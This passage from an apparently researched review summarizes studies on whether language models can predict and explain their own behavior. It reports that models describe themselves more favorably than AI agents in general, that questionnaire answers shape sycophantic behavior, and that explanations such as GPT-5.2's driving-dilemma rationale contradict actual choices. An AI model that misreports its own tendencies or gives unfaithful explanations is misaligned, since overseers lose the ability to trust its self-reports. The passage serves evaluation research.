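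Self-predictions were no better on the evaluations where models differed most. On one of the two policy evaluations, the other models' average was no help, with a correlation of −0.09, but self-predictions made with the exact items reached only 0.11. One reason may be that the items show an agent only the start of a long interaction. Across all the evaluations, self-predictions made with the exact items added a little to what the other models' average already explained, with a partial correlation of 0.12. That could come from self-knowledge or from reading the questions more carefully.

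Models also described themselves too favorably. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves from a description of the evaluation were 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. An evaluator who has to rely on asking a model will therefore get a less biased answer by asking what AI agents in general would do.

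More capable models were not detectably better at saying what they would do. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for direct self-reports was 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller models (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so the frontier models could still be modestly better.

A model wrote the newly generated scenarios from a description of the evaluation, and the researchers ran the tested model on them. The rates measured in these scenarios correlated with the original rates at only 0.14, or 0.11 when the scenario writer had also seen the original questions. The one clear exception was a set of situations in which agents can harm the company they work for, where the correlation was 0.56. Sampling a model's real behavior in the wrong situations can evidently be as poor a guide as asking the model to predict its behavior. OpenAI's deployment simulation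 avoids much of this problem by starting from real conversations.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies asked models to predict different things and compared them with different rivals.

| Study | What the model predicted or judged | Trained to do so? | Comparison | Advantage for the model itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short response | Yes | A different model with the same training examples | 17 points for Llama over GPT-4o |
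| Song and colleagues | Which sentence or next word is better | No | Near-twins and other models | None found |
| Naphade and colleagues | Words, choices and prompts | No | Other models | Present on average |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates across many situations | No, in the main tests | Other models, and questions about AI in general | 0.02 in correlation |

The task probably matters most. When a model reads a prompt, it computes probabilities for the first word of its response, so training may be able to teach it to use that computation to answer a question about the word. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across hundreds of situations is different, because no single run of the network computes it. The model would need to have learned the rate as a fact, and ordinary training does little to teach it. This explanation is untested, but it fits the failures on long responses that Binder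 and colleagues reported.

Fine-tuning also matters, since Binder and colleagues' models predicted their own behavior poorly without it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement didn't carry over to other evaluations, or from predicting rates to predicting behavior on individual prompts.

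The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, and Blandfort and Pawar found almost no such advantage across a wider range of behavior. A trained model may be able to predict the second letter of its response, but there is little evidence so far that a model can predict how often it will mislead users.

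### Questionnaires that change the answer

Some researchers ask models about their personality or intentions instead of asking for a forecast. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of questionnaire on 11 models. One measures the Big Five, broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The other, based on the theory of planned behavior from psychology, asks about one specific action, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

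The researchers ran each model about 54 times per task with different temperatures, random seeds and prompts, and checked whether its questionnaire answers and its behavior varied together. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. This is close to what psychologists find in people. The best correlations for Big Five traits on these tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07.

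The researchers repeated the test with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, because a deployed model doesn't answer a questionnaire before each conversation.

| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the connection between the models' questionnaire answers and their behavior disappeared when the two were tested in separate conversations. The answers stayed fairly consistent between the two setups, but the behavior did not (correlation −0.02), so answering the questionnaire had apparently influenced the behavior it was supposed to predict. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behavior across tasks in separate conversations.

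The implicit-bias result was stable, but models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes in a given run then made more stereotyped associations. An evaluator could use such a relationship, but only after measuring the behavior and finding that it runs opposite to the stated intention.

Giving the models personas made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but it did not clearly restore the connection between answers and behavior in any model that had lost it. A company that gives its chatbot a cautious persona may therefore get more cautious self-descriptions without more cautious behavior.

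### Explanations as evidence about the next case

A model's explanation of a past decision can also provide information about its future behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in only one or two details, once given just the original answer and once given the explanation as well.

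The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so the highest-scoring model's explanations fixed about a third of the wrong predictions.

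To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family; for the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Models therefore seem to add something of their own when they explain themselves, but another model's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the benefit.

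This result is more encouraging than Blandfort and Pawar's, probably because the task is easier. The model has just made a decision, and the next case is almost identical. A case described by a patient's age and blood pressure is also less likely to contain something unexpected than a conversation with a user.

Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where the gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, contrary to its stated preference. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors.

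Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with explanations, so most of the shortfall from 100% was not due to chance.

### Asking a model or running a copy

One experiment compares a model's estimate of its own behavior with likelihoods from the situation it was asked to imagine. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave models 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each that varied the person's race and gender, and one that mentioned neither. For every version, they recorded the log odds of the next token:

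$$\log \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x)}{p(\text{no} \mid x)}.$$

They then asked each model to estimate what it would have decided if it had not known the person's race and gender. The right estimate is the model's decision on the version without those details.

| Average distance from the log odds without race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer, with race and gender shown | 1.34 | 3.85 |
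| Estimate of the answer without them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The estimates were much further off than the models' ordinary answers. GPT-4.1's decision with these details predicted its decision without them better than its own estimate did.

Large differences in log odds don't always change what a model writes. For example, an increase in log odds from 5 to 14 raises the probability of "yes" only from 99.3% to almost 100%. But some of these differences did matter, because the instruction made "yes" much more likely in cases where the models would have said "no" without the information.

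The models did not do well even when the conversation included a clean version of the case and an instruction to consider only that version. The average distances were 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, larger than for their ordinary answers.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. When asked to estimate what they would decide without the race and gender information, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of cases and Qwen in 8%. The models didn't always remove every clue from the prompts they sent, and often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly edited prompt, the models mostly adopted it. That answer is a sample of the model's behavior, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how well the model can predict what it would do.
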